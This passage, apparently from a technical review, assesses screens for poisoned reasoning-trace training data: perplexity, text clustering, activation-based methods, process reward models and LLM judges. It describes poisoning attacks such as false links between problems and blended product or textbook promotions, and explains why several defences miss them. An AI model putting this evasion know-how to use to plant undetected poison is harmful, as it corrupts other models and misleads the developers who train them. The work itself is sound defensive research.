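Chaudhari and colleagues tested perplexity as a screen on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces, apparently scoring each trace as a whole. The scores of poisoned and clean traces overlapped heavily for both the blended and the appended versions of the poison. A cutoff that caught 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.83.

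In the example corpus of 100,000 records, a screen with those rates would remove 150 of the 1,000 poisoned records and 17,820 of the 99,000 clean ones. This would raise the poisoned share from 1% to 1.04%, whereas deleting the same number of records at random would, on average, leave it at 1%.

The test is too small to show that the screen is worse than random deletion. With 15 and 18 traces flagged, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.6, and even 1.6 would be of little use to a developer.

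The comparison is also complicated by subject, because perplexity depends on subject as well as on tampering. All the poisoned traces were about organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, mathematics, biology and crossword puzzles. If ordinary chemistry traces are more predictable than crossword traces, the difference in subject could have hidden a rise in perplexity caused by the poison. If they are less predictable, the subject may account for some of the 15% detection. Scoring the same chemistry traces before and after the alteration would separate the two effects.

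The test does resemble applying one cutoff to a mixed corpus, and the result is discouraging for that use. A developer might do better by comparing each trace with others on the same subject, but the dilution calculation suggests that the signal would still be weak unless the developer also used windows.

### Poison that is easier to predict

Poisoned examples can be more predictable than clean ones, so removing the most surprising records can miss them. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) describes poisoned training examples that repeat the user's original instruction. Because repeated text is easy to predict, these examples had lower average perplexity than the clean ones under all three language models used for scoring. Comparing each example with and without its trigger did not help much either, since the trigger barely changed the perplexity.

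*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern for poison hidden in training data that is supposed to raise benchmark scores. The experimenters scored the inputs with GPT-2, a small, older language model, and set the cutoff to flag 5% of clean inputs.

| Training data | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 2.8% |
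| TweetEval Sentiment (posts to classify by mood) | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0% |

They also trained a model on the poisoned data for two passes and ranked the examples by loss, which is the model's average surprisal on the output it is supposed to learn. On two of the three datasets, essentially every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one. Removing the lowest-loss examples from those two datasets would therefore catch almost all the poisoned ones, whereas a screen for high loss would catch none.

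The paper acknowledges that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but a developer who does not know the attack has to decide in advance which end to remove. Filtering both ends without raising the number of false alarms requires a stricter cutoff at each. These examples were also not long reasoning traces. In the textbook trace, most of the tokens are ordinary chemistry, so learning the attacker's message would lower the loss on only a small part of the record.

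Perplexity is more useful against an attacker who does not try to write naturally. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a way for dataset owners to plant poison that later reveals whether someone trained a model on their data. The poison had an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2 under an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a separate text-quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality. *Winter Soldier* concludes that either filter could remove the poison, but no effort had been made to disguise it. In the textbook attack, by contrast, the attacker has a language model rewrite the trace so that it reads smoothly.

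### Grouping responses by their words

A poisoned record may look ordinary on its own but resemble other poisoned records. RFTC, a method from Chen and colleagues, therefore looks for groups of unusually similar responses.

The first stage reduces the number of records to compare. A small trusted reference model answers each question. RFTC then splits the response in the corpus into sentences and measures how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also appear in the reference model's answer. It marks a response as suspicious if the sentence with the lowest match falls below a cutoff. Chen and colleagues split the responses because a short malicious insertion would barely affect the score of a long text, the same dilution problem that affects perplexity.

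The second stage represents each suspicious response as a list of word weights called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the weight of a word *w* in a response *d* is

$$\text{weight}(w, d) = \text{count of } w \text{ in } d \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{number of responses containing } w}$$

where *N* is the number of responses. A word that appears in every response gets a weight of zero, and a word that appears in 10 of 1,000 has its count multiplied by 4.6. Responses that share uncommon words therefore end up close together.

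RFTC then applies k-means, which divides the responses into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each response to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres. It tries up to ten clusters and stops where adding another brings little improvement. It treats the cluster whose responses are on average farthest from their centre as clean, and removes the others.

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets and a question-answering dataset. They used three kinds of trigger (rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", and a particular sentence structure), with poison rates between 1% and 5%. They also ran it on unpoisoned versions of the same datasets.

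| Dataset | Detection rate | False alarm rate, poison present | False alarm rate, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 (translation) | 96.2–97.6% | 0.0% | 4.74% |
| WMT18 (translation) | 99.7–99.8% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| CoQA (question answering) | 95.9–98.2% | 0.0% | 9.42% |

Attack success fell to zero in every case. These are by far the best figures for any screen discussed so far, but they depend on the poison used. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, each poisoned translation ends with the same rude sentence, "Get out of my way!", which makes up nearly half of one response. Poisoned responses therefore form tight clusters, while clean translations of unrelated sentences have little in common.

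The last column also shows that when a corpus contains no poison, RFTC may still divide the suspicious responses into clusters and remove all but the loosest cluster. So a developer who saw RFTC remove 9% of a corpus could not conclude that the corpus was poisoned.

The good results depend on the first stage. When Chen and colleagues ran the clustering alone on a sample of 10,000 translations with 1% poison, it flagged 23% to 44% of the clean ones. With both stages there were no false alarms, though detection of the rare-word trigger was only 65.4% at that poison rate. Clustering the whole of IWSLT2017 without the first stage needed more memory than their 256-gigabyte machine had.

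That first stage would probably fail on long reasoning. Two good translations of a sentence share many word pairs, but two correct traces for the same problem can take different routes. RFTC judges each response by its worst-matching sentence, so longer traces are more likely to be flagged as suspicious. If each clean sentence had a 1% chance of falling below the cutoff, 95% of clean traces with 300 sentences would be flagged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers is still difficult when a question has no fixed answer. They also removed texts longer than 500 (they do not give the unit) before their experiments.

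The ten altered textbook traces would also be hard to find by clustering. The clustering stage uses whole responses, so if the passages about the book take up 100 of 5,000 tokens, the shared message is 2% of the text. The altered traces might therefore be grouped with clean traces about similar reactions instead of with one another. An attacker could make them even less alike by changing the wording in each record.

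The false-link records would be easier to group because the records for each link all discuss the same two problems, with different values of *x*. In s1K, whose questions cover many subjects, 70 such records would probably form a tight cluster. But in a corpus such as OpenThoughts3, every question has sixteen answers from the same teacher, so clean records form tight clusters too. Removing all the tight clusters would remove much of the corpus.

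### Looking inside a trained model

Other methods compare the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes for every token in a record. If the model has learned a shortcut from poisoned records, its activations on those records may differ from its activations on clean ones, even when the texts look alike.

To screen a corpus with these methods, the developer usually trains a throwaway student on all of it, collects the activations, removes the suspicious records and trains the real student on the rest. Chaudhari and colleagues needed 3 hours and 20 minutes on four H100 processors to train their 14-billion-parameter student on the 1,000 records of s1K. At the same rate, a corpus of 100,000 records would take about 1,300 processor-hours. A smaller throwaway student would take less computing time, but Chaudhari and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded less often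 in smaller models, so a small student might not learn the shortcut that the screen is meant to detect.

In **activation clustering**, the developer represents each record as a list of numbers, its activations from the last hidden layer. Because these lists are long, the developer compresses them, often with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the records differ most. K-means then splits the records into two clusters, and the developer treats one of them, usually the smaller, as suspicious. K-means produces two clusters even when the corpus contains no poison.

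The **spectral signatures** method scores each record instead of dividing the corpus in two. The developer subtracts the average activations from every record's activations and finds the direction in which the records vary most. A record's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the developer removes the records with the highest scores.

The method works only if the poison creates the largest variation. Suppose clean records have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and poison moves records by 5 along it. If 1% of the corpus is poisoned, the total variance along that direction is

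$$1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 5^2 \approx 1.25$$

Suppose clean records also have a standard deviation of 2 along another direction, perhaps because some are about mathematics and others about chemistry. The variance along that direction is 4, so the method selects it and misses the poison. If 20% of the records were poisoned, the variance along the poison's direction would be 5, and the method would find the poison.

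**SPECTRE**, a 2021 refinement, addresses the same problem by first estimating the average and spread of the clean records with statistical methods that a few strange records cannot distort much. It then rescales the data so that clean records have a variance of about 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance along the subject difference falls from 4 to 1, while the variance along the poison's direction stays at 1.25 and now stands out. SPECTRE then scores each record by how far it extends in the directions with excess variance and removes the records with the highest scores.

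Rescaling does not remove random variation, however. With 1,000 records and 100 dimensions, chance alone produces directions with a variance of about 1.7, which would hide the poison's variance of 1.25. Enlarging the corpus or compressing the activations to fewer dimensions reduces this noise, but compression may discard the direction that contains the poison.

**Isolation forests.** This general-purpose method does not look for a special direction. It repeatedly picks one measurement and a cutoff at random and splits the records in two, until each record is alone. Unusual records tend to be alone after only a few splits. The forest averages the number of splits over many random trees and converts it to a score:

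$$\text{score} = 2^{-h/c}$$

where *h* is the record's average number of splits and *c* is the number expected for an ordinary record. In a sample of 256 records, *c* is about 10.2. A record that takes 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores 0.76.

An isolation forest works best when poisoned records are few and scattered. The 210 false-link records are 17% of the combined corpus, so they would make up about 44 of every 256 sampled records. Because they resemble one another, they would take many splits to separate and so would look ordinary. This resemblance would help a clustering method find them. The ten textbook traces would make up only two or three records per sample, so an isolation forest might find them if the poison moved their activations far enough.

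That is uncertain, because averaging activations over 5,000 tokens also dilutes the effect of 100 unusual tokens, reducing it to a fiftieth. Using only the last token's activations avoids this, but they may mostly reflect the final answer, which is unchanged in both test traces.

### How the internal methods have performed

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on an attack without triggers. The attack left the task descriptions unchanged and replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job. In that respect, it is closer to woven-in content than the rude translations are. Each training set had 1,200 examples, and the code averaged 44 to 50 tokens.

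Of the three models tested, spectral signatures worked best on CodeT5+. With 5% poison, the method detected 28% of the poisoned examples, and 14% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3. With 20% poison, the ratio rose to 4, but detection fell to 25%. On CodeBERT with 20% poison, the method flagged clean examples at a higher rate than poisoned ones.

Activation clustering was unstable. On clean data, one version flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%, although both used the same trained model. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, rarely exceeded 30 to 50%, even though up to a fifth of the data was poisoned.

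Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better than either method. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, it caught 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and flagged 80 of the 1,140 clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 8. It had the advantage of rules describing the kind of flaw the attacker wanted to plant. Nobody could write such rules for an unknown message in a chemistry trace.

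Internal methods have done much better when triggers were present. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores. The first, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a text's activations are from those of clean texts, adjusted for the normal spread in each direction. The second measures whether the activations change mainly in one direction as the text passes through the layers. Averaged over three text-classification datasets, four attacks and four models, *DUP* detected 93.7% of poisoned texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones, a likelihood ratio of about 16.

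The average includes some weak results. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word, the method missed 44% of the poisoned film-review texts given to BERT, an older language model. The models had trained on data that was 20% poisoned, and the method needed a set of texts known to be clean. It flagged triggered inputs to a finished model and did not screen a training corpus. If someone uploads altered reasoning but leaves the questions unchanged, as in both test traces, the method has no trigger to find.

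Changing what the screen measures may not help against hidden traits. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived eleven data-level defences.

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE, isolation forests or RFTC on reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. The methods had little success in Improta's experiments, where the code was about a hundredth of that length, and the calculations above suggest that the poison would be harder to find in longer traces.

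## Process reward models that score each step

A process reward model reads a question and its solution and scores each step. Developers built these models to help language models solve problems, mostly by choosing the best of several attempts or by rewarding good steps during training. A screener could use one to look for traces with bad steps. The model needs no reference answer when it runs, so it might catch a triggered wrong answer even when the question has no reference answer.

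### Valid steps and the first error

A step is valid if it follows from the question and the steps before it. Chi and Wang (2026) define validity exactly for formal logic in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. Under their definition, a step is valid if a fixed set of rules can derive its conclusion from the starting facts and the earlier steps. Written mathematics needs a looser standard. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to look for miscalculations, unsupported deductions or assumptions, misused concepts, and missing conditions or justifications.

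After a mistake, it is hard to define whether later steps are valid. If a step gives x = 2 where the correct value is 3, the next step may double x and get 4. The doubling is done correctly, but 4 is wrong for the problem. Researchers therefore usually have the scorer find the first error or report that there is none.

Many scorers give each step *t* a probability *r*ₜ of being correct. These probabilities can be combined into a probability for each possible position of the first error:

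$$P(\text{first error at step } j) = (1 - r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

If three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 of being correct, there is a 10% chance that the first error is at step 1, an 18% chance that it is at step 2 and a 58% chance that it is at step 3. The remaining 14% is the chance that the solution contains no error.

### Where the training labels come from

The most direct method is to have people mark the steps. PRM800K, which OpenAI published in 2023, contains such labels for model-written solutions to competition problems. Training on these labels raises the probability that the formula assigns to the marked position. Labelling is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and still discarded about 30% of the labelled solutions because too few annotators agreed on where the first error was.

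Math-Shepherd introduced an automatic way to label steps that needs only the correct final answer. A language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. Some versions mark a step as good if any continuation succeeds.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that these labels measure the chance of later success rather than whether the step is correct. A capable model can notice a mistake and still reach the right answer.

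Their own method uses final answers without sampling any continuations. It assumes that a solution with a wrong answer contains at least one bad step. The model estimates the probability *p*ₜ that an error has occurred by step *t*, and training compares a combination of these estimates with whether the final answer was right. Using only the highest estimate seems natural, but the model then learned to judge solutions at the last step and gave uninformative values for all the others. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average that favours high estimates:

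$$\text{estimate for the solution} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.37. The weighted average is 0.52 with *α* = 1 and 0.90 with *α* = 0.1, but every step still has some weight in training.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) also uses only final answers. Its model, TIPS, writes out an analysis, labels each step, and predicts whether the whole solution is right. Training rewards only the overall prediction, on the theory that a model has to check the steps to predict well. The written analysis was essential, as one model's step-level score rose by 13.9 points with it and 0.7 without it. The method failed on one 7-billion-parameter model, which kept getting better at predicting the outcome while its step labels got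 worse.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use no labels of either kind. They place a plus or minus sign after each step and measure the probability an ordinary language model assigns to those signs. They do this for several solutions at once, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They train a scorer, uPRM, to choose the error positions with the highest combined probability.

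### Scores on ProcessBench

ProcessBench is the usual test of these models. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from four collections, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). A scorer has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy separately on solutions with an error (*a*) and on solutions without one (*b*), then take the harmonic mean:

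$$F1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A model that always reports no error scores 100% on sound solutions (*b*) and 0% on faulty ones (*a*), so its F1 is zero. On the Omni-MATH problems, OpenAI's o1-mini correctly identifies the first error in 74.8% of faulty solutions and passes 91.7% of sound ones, for an F1 of 82.4.

The table gives the average F1 over the four collections. The uPRM average is calculated from the four scores that Gadetsky and colleagues report. The LCA score comes from Jia and colleagues, the GPRM-14B score from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from the comparison by Fan and colleagues.

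| Model | What it learned step scoring from | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 28.9 |
| LCA (7B) | Final answers | 40.2 |
| uPRM (14B) | No labels | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model's analyses, then hard cases from PRM800K | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled continuations and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
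| TIPS (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | Final answers | 85.2 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompt only | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompt only | 79.4 |
| o1-mini | Prompt only | 87.9 |

TIPS scores highest of the trained models here, although it has only 4 billion parameters and was trained on only 3,200 solutions. It still scores below o1-mini, a general-purpose model from 2024. The base models and training data differ from row to row, so the table is only a rough guide to which kind of label works best. But two of the scorers are both built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their results suggest that human labels are much better than sampled continuations for finding errors.

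### Long traces and self-correction

Solutions in ProcessBench average between 5 and 9 steps, depending on the collection, and fewer than 10% have 15 or more. Distillation traces are much longer and may contain mistakes that are later corrected.

Jia and colleagues define correctness so that a solution with an error stays incorrect whatever comes later. A screen that applied this definition directly would flag a trace that calculates 17 × 6 as 112, then checks and corrects it to 102, even though the error does no harm to the solution. Jia and colleagues assume no self-correction in their main analysis, though they propose a way to convert traces that backtrack.

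GPRM tries to solve this problem by taking later steps into account when it judges each step. It receives the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and all the later steps. It checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later reasoning uses it sensibly, whether it is correct in itself, and whether it still helps answer the question.

Zhang and colleagues found that without the later steps, the scorer located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, misplaced it in 37.6%, and missed it in 13.2%. Including the later steps cut the misplaced share to 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to useful detours that the scorer no longer marked as errors. This is good evidence that including the later steps helps, but every case contained an error, so the results can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate on long clean traces.

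Reading ahead also takes more compute. For a trace of 5,000 tokens and 100 steps, GPRM processes about 5,000 tokens for each step, or 500,000 in total, unless it can reuse some of the computation. A corpus of 100,000 such traces would take 50 billion tokens. The scorer from Jia and colleagues gets all its step scores from one pass over the trace, so it would need only 0.5 billion.

### Splitting the trace and setting a cutoff

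To use a scorer as a screen, a developer splits each trace into steps, scores them, and flags the trace if its lowest score falls below a cutoff.

Splitting a trace at blank lines is simple, but models use blank lines inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues had a language model put the breaks in more sensible places, and it changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions. A screener who did the same should check that the model changed only the spacing, because it might reword a sentence the attacker planted so that it no longer looks odd.

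Researchers have tried several ways to decide which steps count as errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the change in score from one step to the next, with a cutoff chosen on one part of ProcessBench. For screening, it would be better to choose the cutoff on known clean traces from the same teacher.

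Some step scores are unsuitable for comparing traces. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives step scores from the internal routing of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The method rescales the measurements within each trace to find its least confident step. Every trace has such a step, so a low score is weak evidence that one trace is worse than another.

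### How false alarms compound

Flagging a trace for any low-scoring step causes the same problem as flagging it for any surprising window. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, about 63% of clean 100-step traces are flagged. If the scorer also flags 90% of poisoned steps, its likelihood ratio for a single step is 90. A 100-step trace with one poisoned step has a 96% chance of being flagged, compared with 63% for a clean trace, so the ratio for whole traces is only about 1.5. In the example corpus of 100,000 records, this screen would remove about 963 of the 1,000 poisoned records and 62,800 of the 99,000 clean ones.

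A false alarm rate of 1% per step is realistic for current models. The sound Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench average 7.4 steps, so the share of them that a model passes gives a rough false alarm rate per step. The table uses the results that Zhang and colleagues list and extends them to 100 steps, again assuming independent mistakes.

| Model | Sound solutions passed | Implied false alarms per step | Clean 100-step traces flagged |
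|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 91.7% | 1.2% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 86.1% | 2.0% | 87% |
| GPRM-14B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 96% |

At GPRM-14B's rate, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.04, even if the screen caught every poisoned trace. The scorer's mistakes probably cluster in difficult traces, which would make the true figures in the last column lower. A stricter cutoff would also lower them, but the screen would miss more poison. To flag only 5% of clean 100-step traces, the scorer could flag no more than about one valid step in 2,000.

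### Minimum, mean, last step or product

A developer could use the mean, the last score or the product of all the scores instead of the lowest score. In the table, every valid step scores 0.95, the one bad step scores 0.05, and the trace recovers afterwards.

| Rule | Clean, 10 steps | Clean, 100 steps | One bad step in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.941 |
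| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |

The mean dilutes the bad step, as average perplexity dilutes an unusual passage. If the scores of valid steps varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bad step would lower the mean by about 0.9 of the mean's own standard deviation. A cutoff that flagged 5% of clean traces would then catch only about 23% of the poisoned ones.

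The last step's score doesn't reveal an earlier bad step if the trace has recovered by then. The product of the step scores penalises length so heavily that the clean 100-step trace scores far below the clean 10-step trace. The minimum score responds most clearly to a single bad step, but it needs separate cutoffs for short and long traces, as the most surprising window does.

Rules that work well for choosing answers may work poorly for screening. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the last step's score was slightly better than the product of the step scores for choosing among several solutions to a problem. That task mainly requires identifying the right final answer, but a screener also has to find bad reasoning that ends in a right answer.

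### Invalid steps in clean traces

A step screen assumes that poisoned traces contain invalid steps and that most clean traces do not. ProcessBench casts doubt on the second assumption, because many solutions with correct final answers contained errors that nobody had planted. Even a perfect scorer would flag all of these solutions. The last column shows the highest likelihood ratio this scorer could reach if it also caught every poisoned trace.

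| Source of problems | Correct-answer solutions with an error | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 29 |
| MATH | 18.8% | 5.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 3.1 |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 1.9 |

The solutions came from open models available in 2024, and a better teacher would probably make fewer uncorrected mistakes. But a long trace can contain more mistakes that the teacher later corrects. For hard problems, an invalid step is weak evidence of tampering, and a developer might do better to look for the same unusual error in many traces.

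### Whether a poisoned step is invalid

Step screens work best against triggered wrong answers. In the earlier example, the extra multiplication by 1.3 is an unsupported step, so a good scorer should flag it without knowing the right answer.

In a similar test, Chi and Wang took logically correct chains of reasoning, changed one step in each, and recalculated the later steps to be consistent with the mistake. A symbolic prover checked that the changed step did not follow from the earlier ones, or that it broke the structure of the argument. They then translated the chains into ordinary language and tested models on 100 of them, each with 7 to 10 steps. Gemini-3.1 found the first error in 82.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 57.5% and GPT-4o in 16%. These were general-purpose models answering prompts, and the errors came from fixed templates, whereas an attacker could choose subtler ones.

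The false link between the factorial and Fibonacci problems is also an invalid step, and a scorer that is capable enough at mathematics should flag it. If the developer includes the final answer as the last step, the scorer may also catch the jump from 30 to 120 when x = 5.

However, a scorer trained on sampled continuations might rate the false claim highly. Suppose a model continuing from that claim returns to the factorial problem 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations returns to it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, and one is enough to label the claim good under the any-success rule. When both products end in 000, continuations that stay with the Fibonacci problem also reach the right answer, so the claim could get a perfect label under either rule.

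Training on final answers has a similar weakness. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, which violates the assumption behind their labels. An attacker who plants false links creates such cases deliberately. Checking later steps for support may not help either, because the Fibonacci calculation uses the false claim in an orderly way and a scorer might count that as support.

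Woven-in content is even harder to detect because a step can be malicious without being invalid. A true recommendation of a real product is irrelevant to a chemistry problem, but it contains no error and does not affect the reasoning around it. A catalogue search would show that the invented textbook does not exist, but the principle the trace attributes to it may still be correct. Continuations from either passage would usually reach the right reactant, so a scorer trained on them would have no basis for giving either passage a low score.

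Other woven-in messages are false. For example, the rule that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic is a conceptual error that a scorer with enough chemistry knowledge could flag. A scorer with the relevant knowledge could also flag exaggerated claims about how anonymous a VPN makes its user. A step screen's ability to catch woven-in content therefore depends on whether the message is false, which the attacker can often choose.

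A scorer could also look for steps that do not help answer the question. GPRM checks whether a step serves the question, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that favours steps that move a model towards the correct answer. A product recommendation should score poorly on both, but so would many harmless remarks, repeated checks and abandoned attempts.

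Current scorers also seem to be worse at recognising unnecessary steps than incorrect ones. On PRMBench, another test of step scorers, GPRM-14B scored 67.2 on simplicity, the category for redundant and circular reasoning, and 77.6 on soundness. Neither category includes planted advertising, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the model would catch a textbook recommendation.

### Use as a data filter

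The results above do not show how well process reward models detect deliberate poison. The errors in ProcessBench arose naturally, and Chi and Wang planted theirs to train and test scorers, not to give a student model a hidden behaviour. The results also do not measure how a student model changes when a developer uses a process reward model to clean the distillation data.

The nearest evidence on quality comes from a test in which Fan and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem and used TIPS to choose one. Its choices were right 73.3% of the time on average, compared with 67.8% for a majority vote. At least one of the eight solutions was right 78.1% of the time.

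A developer with sixteen traces for each question, as in OpenThoughts3, could use a scorer in the same way and keep only the few that score highest. It is unclear whether this would produce a better student, since filtering for correct answers did not help in the OpenThoughts trials. Selecting by score could also favour an attacker who adds a valid recommendation to an excellent trace, because the altered trace might outrank clean ones with ordinary mistakes.

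## Language-model judges that read the whole trace

A process reward model scores steps one at a time, so it can pass a trace that contains an advertisement if each step is valid. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads the question, trace and final answer together and follows written instructions about what to look for. The developer does not have to train it on labelled steps and can change the instructions at any time.

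### What a judge looks for and returns

The instructions can tell the judge to check whether the reasoning is coherent, whether it digresses unnecessarily, and whether it supports the final answer. The factorial trace for x = 5 should fail on coherence because of its false link, and on support because its result does not match the record's answer. The textbook trace is coherent and supports its answer, so a judge could object only to the small digression of crediting a book.

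Some judges return a verdict and others a score, usually with a sentence of explanation. With a verdict, the developer removes every record that the judge labels inconsistent and has no cutoff to adjust. Scores let the developer choose a cutoff, which might mean removing every trace rated 4 or below. A scale of whole numbers from 1 to 10 has only nine useful cutoffs, so the developer may not be able to get a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. Averaging several readings of each trace would give finer control but take several times as much compute.

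### DeepSeek-R1 and the false links

Foerster and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the full text of each record and asked for a verdict on whether it contained "any logical inconsistencies or breaks in the flow of reasoning". They ran this judge on 210 clean records from s1K and 210 from each of three poisoned sets. One set contained the chain from factorials to Mersenne numbers. Another linked four problems about intervals, such as finding how many rooms a list of meetings needs. The last linked four problems about subsequences, the lists left after removing some items from a longer one.

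| Records | Flagged | Likelihood ratio | Average time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean s1K | 43.9% | – | 55 seconds |
| Factorials and related products | 98.6% | 2.2 | 29 seconds |
| Intervals | 63.8% | 1.5 | 57 seconds |
| Subsequences | 66.8% | 1.5 | 42 seconds |

The judge caught nearly all the factorial records, but it also flagged almost half of the clean ones. It did much worse on the other two sets, whose problems are harder to tell apart.

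Some of those problems are related. In the list 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, the longest increasing subsequence has three numbers (1, 2, 5), so the minimum number of removals that leaves an increasing list is 5 − 3 = 2. A sound trace for the removal problem may therefore solve the subsequence problem first, and the judge has to check whether the trace then does the subtraction. Foerster and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used another DeepSeek model to classify their student models' outputs, and ended up inspecting almost every trace by hand.

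As in the perplexity test, the poisoned and clean records differ in subject. If DeepSeek-R1 also flags many honest traces about subsequences, less of the 66.8% is due to the poison than it seems.

### Sorting the flagged traces

Foerster and colleagues then tried to separate malicious inconsistencies from ordinary ones. They took the judge's one-sentence explanations for 210 clean and 210 poisoned records, apparently from the subsequence set, and used DeepSeek-R1 to group them by underlying cause and count the explanations in each group.

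It returned 20 groups. The largest were incorrect calculations or conclusions (42), mishandled longest increasing subsequences (35), mishandled algorithmic problems (30) and contradictions in reasoning (28). No label described a switch from one problem to another. The experimenters could recognise their poison in the groups about subsequences, but concluded that a developer who did not already know about the poison would find it far harder to recognise.

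The counts are also doubtful because they add up to 331, although the judge flagged only about 232 of the 420 records. It would be safer to have the model label each explanation and count the labels with ordinary code.

Even so, six of the groups, with 135 of the explanations, concern subsequences or similar algorithms. In a corpus as varied as s1K, a reviewer might wonder why so many faulty traces are about the same few puzzles. This clue would be weaker in practice than in this test, where half of the records were poisoned. A corpus with sixteen traces per question would also contain natural groups of similar mistakes.

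### Gemini 2.5 Pro and woven-in content

Chaudhari and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to rate each trace from 1 (highly inconsistent) to 10 (highly consistent). They instructed it to look for irrelevant tangents as well as inconsistencies, but not to penalize any branch that made sense to consider, even if it was not the best route to the answer. They tested the judge on 100 clean traces and 100 poisoned ones.

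At a cutoff where the judge flagged 2% of the clean traces, it flagged 4% of the poisoned ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. At a cutoff where it flagged 14% of the clean traces, it flagged 41% of the traces with an appended message (a ratio of 2.9) but only 18% of those with a blended message (a ratio of 1.3).

The samples are small. The ratio for blended messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.4, so the test does not show that the judge beats random deletion on them. The evidence is stronger for appended messages, where the plausible range is about 1.7 to 5. The result at 2% is based on only two clean traces and about four poisoned ones.

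The subject also mattered. Blended traces that brought VPNs into chemistry problems tended to score lower than clean traces, but those that promoted the chemistry textbook were considerably harder to distinguish from clean traces.

Blending works so well against this kind of judge because the judge checks for breaks in the flow, which the attacker's model has already smoothed over. Chaudhari and colleagues told a language model to find natural places for the message and to add bridging phrases such as "This reminds me of".

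The next table applies both judges to the example corpus of 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are poisoned.

| Judge and poison | Poisoned records left | Clean records removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, factorials | 14 | 43,461 |
| DeepSeek-R1, intervals | 362 | 43,461 |
| DeepSeek-R1, subsequences | 332 | 43,461 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2% false alarms | 960 | 1,980 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, appended, 14% false alarms | 590 | 13,860 |
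| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blended, 14% false alarms | 820 | 13,860 |

Only the factorial row comes close to the limit of about 11 surviving records given by Souly and colleagues' formula, and in that row the judge also deletes 44% of the clean data. A developer with sixteen traces for each question might accept that loss, since most questions would keep several. But false alarms probably occur mostly on hard questions, some of which could lose every trace.

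### Why clean traces fail the test

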